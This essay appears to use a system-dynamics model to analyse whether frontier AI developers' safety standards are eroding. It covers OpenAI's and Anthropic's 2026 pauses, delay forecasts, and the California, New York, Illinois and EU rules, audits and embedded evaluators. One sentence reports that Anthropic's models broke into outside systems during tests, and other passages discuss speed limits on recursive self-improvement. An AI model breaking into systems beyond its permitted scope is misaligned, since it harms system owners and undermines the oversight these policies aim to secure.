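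This is the clearest case against the view that developers' safety standards are eroding. OpenAI had a product nearly ready and pulled it because it failed the company's standard. OpenAI probably lost little by doing so, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale. It also did not tie "the bar" to any published threshold, so outsiders cannot check how high it was or whether the next model will face the same one. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay more than a permanent cancellation. A delay would still be corrective action, provided OpenAI fixed the model's behaviour in the meantime.

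### Anthropic's delays in November

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, which is how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reason: Anthropic had decided to "require a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". This was the reverse of eroding goals, because Anthropic raised its standard and then delayed the work to close the resulting gap.

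Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up with development, Eadicicco reported. It will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve its successors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical employees had already switched to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow from the teams that build the models. Reassigning people is harder to undo than changing a date, so it may be a better sign of lasting change.

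Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay differs from OpenAI's August pause and from the usual course of the archetype, in which an organisation drifts until a crisis. But Anthropic had already had a crisis of sorts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic, too, had admitted in the summer that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. By November it also faced public criticism. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

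Some readers suspected that the delay was less than it seemed. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without knowing the original schedule. Another commenter replied that a false claim this public would probably lead a whistleblower to come forward, and a third pointed to the staff moves as a real sacrifice.

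Anthropic has delayed for longer before. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that it held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Anthropic had no product on the market then. In 2026 it had customers, shareholders and rivals at a similar level, so a six-week delay was a bigger sacrifice than it would have been earlier.

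### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to measure the effect with a quantitative model of AI progress in which AI systems gradually take over AI research. To assess a policy, the group compares when certain milestones arrive with and without it. Because the inputs are very uncertain, the model produces a wide range of outcomes, and the group reports the median. Lifland (2026) gives the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

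| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI speeds up its own development | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI speeds up its own development | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 months |
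| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

The pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 5 to 7% of its length, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay has so little effect because only the training run stops, and Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and running smaller experiments. A run that begins in January should therefore start from a better position than one that began in November, and make up most of the lost time. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model and keeps the newest model out of the research that would produce the next one. The estimates for the longer wait are on the high side because they assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

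Lifland wants much more than Anthropic has offered. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China. Even so, he called the essay a step in the right direction.

His estimate measures how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, which is not enough to judge whether the delay was worthwhile. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve its security and alignment before training began. In the earlier model, the delay barely reduces d, the pressure from rising capability, but it could still raise S, the protection that the safeguards provide. Six weeks of work on protecting the weights is worth the same whether dangerous capabilities arrive three days or three months later. It would be worth little only if Anthropic used the time poorly.

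### Competition and the limits of a voluntary pause

Hermle and Leicht predicted that investors would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have attracted buyers. But investors did not punish the delay. OpenAI, which is still private, also accepted real costs in August.

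Competition still seems to have limited how long the pauses lasted. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A six-week delay fits within that gap. OpenAI's August pause did too, as the company described Astra on its release as better than Anthropic's most advanced models. Both developers have shown that they will delay their work by weeks, but neither has yet had to choose between its standard and its place at the frontier. The eroding-goals reading predicts that a developer facing that choice would lower its standard. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

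A company can also reverse a voluntary delay. The earlier model gives a rough idea of how much that matters. If the pressure on the organisation with a drifting standard and a = 0.2 falls to zero for five periods midway through the 50, then returns, the standard ends at 81.6 and performance at 73.6. Each is 2 points higher than without the pause, but both are again falling by 0.4 a period. If the organisation also raises its standard by 10 points during the pause, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they raised theirs, both end a further 8 points higher. They still fall at the same rate, because neither the pause nor the higher standard changes b, the readiness to lower the standard when a gap opens.

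Judging by these numbers, which are again illustrative, the measures a developer keeps after a pause can matter more than how long the pause lasts. OpenAI has kept its new monitoring and isolation rules and plans to write them into its framework. Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time, but for now it can end the training delay whenever it chooses. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves Anthropic to decide how much progress is enough.

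## Fixing the standard from outside

System dynamics offers two remedies for eroding goals. One is Meadows's advice to keep the goal absolute, which leaves the organisation to enforce it on itself. The other is to tie the goal to something the organisation doesn't control. The Systems Thinker suggests comparing performance with that of similar organisations or, better, asking customers. It warns that an arbitrary reference point will also be easy to change.

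Neither suggestion transfers well to AI safety. A competitor clause already lets a developer measure itself against its rivals, which is how several firms can lower their standards together. Customers could have told Ore-Ida that its Tater Tots had gone soft, but an AI developer's customers can't see how well it guards its model weights. A catastrophe would also harm people who never bought anything from the developer. That leaves laws, independent audits and public commitments as the main candidates for an external anchor, something outside the organisation that holds its standard in place.

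### What an anchor does to the model

In the earlier model, the standard G could only move down towards performance S. An anchor adds a pull back towards the original level of 100. In each period:

- S changes by ax − d
- G changes by −bx + c(100 − G)

Here c is the strength of the anchor. As before, x is the gap, a is the strength of corrective action, b is the readiness to lower the standard and d is the pressure on performance. With a = 0.2, b = 0.05 and d = 2, the model eventually settles as follows.

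| Anchor | Standard (G) | Performance (S) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | Falls by 0.4 a period | Falls by 0.4 a period | 8 |
| Weak (c = 0.05) | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Strong (c = 0.5) | 99 | 89 | 10 |

Even the weak anchor stops the drift, but neither anchor closes the gap. Performance holds steady only when corrective action, ax, equals the pressure, d, so the gap, x, settles at d/a however strong the anchor is. An anchor keeps the shortfall visible and preserves the motive to fix it, but closing the gap takes more corrective action or less pressure.

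This limit matters more if the pressure grows, as it probably does in AI. If d doubled to 4, the strong anchor would still hold the standard at 98, but performance would fall to 78.

### Laws that enforce a developer's own standard

A law can work like the anchor in the model only if it sets a level of safety that the developer did not choose, equivalent to the model's 100. The three American state laws on the most advanced AI models do not set such a level.

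The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a safety framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds and safeguards, and must then follow that framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't limit how high that risk can be. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

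New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follow the same template. New York's wording is a little stricter because developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject. Both states also require developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate, but it covers owners, addresses and contacts, not safety.

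| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

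All three states let a developer change its framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer can therefore weaken a requirement up to 30 days before explaining why, and it does not need any official's approval.

In the model, these laws reduce b, because having to defend a change in public makes lowering the standard less attractive. Halving b cuts the drift from 0.4 to about 0.2 points a period, but the drift continues without an outside reference point. The penalties could even encourage developers to lower their standards. California can fine a developer for breaking its framework but not for weakening it, so a company that expects to fall short can avoid the fine by weakening the requirement first. Meeting the old requirement would in many cases cost more than the fine anyway, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual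 revenue for any company large enough to have these duties.

The laws are stronger against hidden erosion. All three states prohibit materially misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its own framework, so a developer that kept its stated standard while its implicit one slipped would risk breaking the law. California and Illinois also protect employees who report violations. All three states require a report on each new model, with a summary of the risk assessments, by the time it is released. To defend a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a developer would have to argue that public access was mainly meant to help develop or evaluate the model.

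The European Union goes further with its AI Act, which covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how developers can comply. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must define what level of risk is acceptable and must not proceed with a model that exceeds it. When it revises its framework, it sends the new version to the EU's AI Office with a log of what changed and why. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework linked to the Code, with a section on what should trigger a reassessment.

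The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. But under the AI Act, the European Commission can tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. None of the three state laws gives officials a comparable power.

### What the compliance frameworks leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to satisfy these laws, and both have kept their original safety policies as voluntary ones. Anthropic was the first major developer to release such a document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote in its announcement that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". But the promise to pause was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which stayed outside the compliance framework. SB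 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped that promise two months later, and it did not prevent this.

OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. The rule that OpenAI followed when it paused work on the unreleased Astra in August 2026 is one of its most demanding, and it is in the Preparedness Framework, the document that OpenAI can change most freely.

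The two kinds of document may overlap. The California Legislature defined a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a prosecutor could argue that a voluntary policy counts as one. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a company can weaken a voluntary promise but risks breaking the law if it lies about whether it is keeping one.

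The legal documents also cover some risks that the companies removed from their voluntary policies. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. Anthropic's compliance framework covers all of them, as does California's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI took persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its legal framework includes "harmful manipulation", one of the risks that the EU Code requires signatories to address. OpenAI calls its work on this risk "exploratory" and has not set risk tiers for it. So far, the law has been better at keeping risks covered than at maintaining the level of protection against them.

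### Auditors and embedded evaluators

The model assumes that everyone knows the size of the gap. In practice, outsiders depend on the developer's own account of its safeguards, and audits are meant to give them an independent measurement of S. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

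Illinois lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience with technical specialists in AI safety and must be able to see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises and take no notes away. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, and the state is guaranteed only the redacted version.

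The Illinois General Assembly directed auditors to check whether a developer substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. Auditors do not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer that lowered its standard and then met it could pass. Auditors also cannot block a release. A yearly audit may come long after a release, since a developer can go from first warning to release within a month, as OpenAI did with Astra.

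Such audits could easily become a formality. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that the auditor must assess the developer's "internal controls", a term that the Act does not define. The Systems Thinker warns that when people in an organisation do not understand the purpose of a goal, they drift back to whatever corrective actions look good on the chosen measure. A developer could likewise perfect its paperwork while its safeguards fell behind.

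The Act offers some protection against this. The lead auditor must sign the report and explain any material departure from the requirements, which would give the state attorney general a starting point for a case. Skipping the audit carries the same penalties as breaking the framework. The audit requirement may also help create competent auditors. Anthropic has argued that broader outside review is not yet feasible because there are no well-established organisations to do it. Williams and Freund replied that a commitment to work with such organisations would encourage people to found them. A legal duty on every large developer should encourage this more reliably.

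An embedded evaluator works inside the company year-round. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading developer give a team from an outside organisation such as METR continuous access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for others, and Amodei wrote in November that the work had begun.

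Continuous access suits a fast-moving industry better than an annual visit, and evaluators who watch training could notice a shortfall before the company has a finished product to sell. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors can rely on a regulator's legal powers, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators voluntarily. Amodei describes the evaluators' role as verifying, reporting and advising, which doesn't include stopping a release.

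### The record of public commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, as Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* recounts. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

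The companies kept the first promise better than the second. Williams and Freund counted twelve developers with frameworks by early 2026, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit. xAI had only a draft by the deadline. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI, still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in July 2026. All four companies that the institute criticised for retreating from their pause pledges had made the Seoul promise, Google DeepMind through its parent company.

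The Seoul commitments carried no penalties, so companies that broke them faced little more than criticism and poor grades. A public promise acts on b, as the state laws do, because a company that lowers its standard hurts its reputation. The harm is smaller when several companies back away at once, because none of them stands out. The commitments may still have helped legislators, since the frameworks that companies wrote voluntarily became the basis for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules.

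### Proposals for a binding level of safety

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would "formalize practices" that leading developers already followed. Such a law can stop companies from abandoning those practices, but it bases its standard on existing performance, when the dangers may be growing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a much stricter arrangement as the best in the long term, with outside bodies deciding which developers have to show that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. Those bodies would set a standard that does not depend on existing performance and that a developer could not lower by rewriting its own policy.

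Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that Anthropic was not pushing hard enough for regulation, given its own claim that no company could solve the problem alone. Amodei's November essay went further than the company's earlier proposals, which focused on transparency. He wants federal legislation to include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader effort to pace frontier AI development. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which then build their own.

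Risk assessments, audits and evaluators would mainly help measure the gap better. The speed limit and the pacing would reduce d. In the anchored model, lowering d from 2 to 1 halves the gap from 10 to 5, which no increase in c can do. These two limits would also bind competitors, which removes the main reason developers give for not slowing down alone.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but considers Anthropic's idea of a high standard "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law modelled on the best current practice would hold the industry to too low a standard.

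### Whether an outside standard would hold

Rules about a fast-changing technology quickly become outdated. A threshold of 10²⁶ calculations may soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones that need less computing power, and a safeguard that lawmakers specify today may be useless against next year's models. The existing laws partly address this. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions every year, and a New York regulator can add reporting requirements without a new statute. A law could also fix the acceptable risk and let developers choose the safeguards. It would stay relevant longer, but someone would have to measure the risk, and Anthropic's experience with its biology tests suggests that the results may be too ambiguous to settle an argument.

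Another objection is that strict national rules would let foreign rivals take the lead. This is a weak objection to the current state laws, because publishing documents hardly slows a developer down. New York's law also applies to any model that operates in the state, wherever its developer is based, although foreign companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from most of the duties. The objection is more serious for a law that could delay or block a release. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports tighter export controls as part of the same plan. His answer would be weaker if Chinese developers caught up.

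Regulators can also let their standards drift. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill stricter than SB 53. The vetoed bill included annual audits and a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down (ZwillGen, 2025), and SB 53 contains neither. New York cut the maximum penalties in its RAISE Act by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This brought them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final version also left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts had contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

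These changes are weak evidence of eroding goals, since lawmakers made them before the rules took effect and early drafts are often bargaining positions. Illinois then moved in the opposite direction by adding audits. A closer match is the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. The delay may be sensible, and the rules for the most capable models are separate, but it resembles the receding deadline that Marais and Leveson describe.

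In the model, if the reference point of 100 fell by 0.2 a period, the standard and performance would eventually fall at the same rate, however strong the anchor. Having several regulators offers some protection, because one can keep its rules strict while another relaxes them. Congress could remove that protection by overriding state laws such as SB 53. Amodei, who opposes broad federal preemption, wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would let states set stricter rules.
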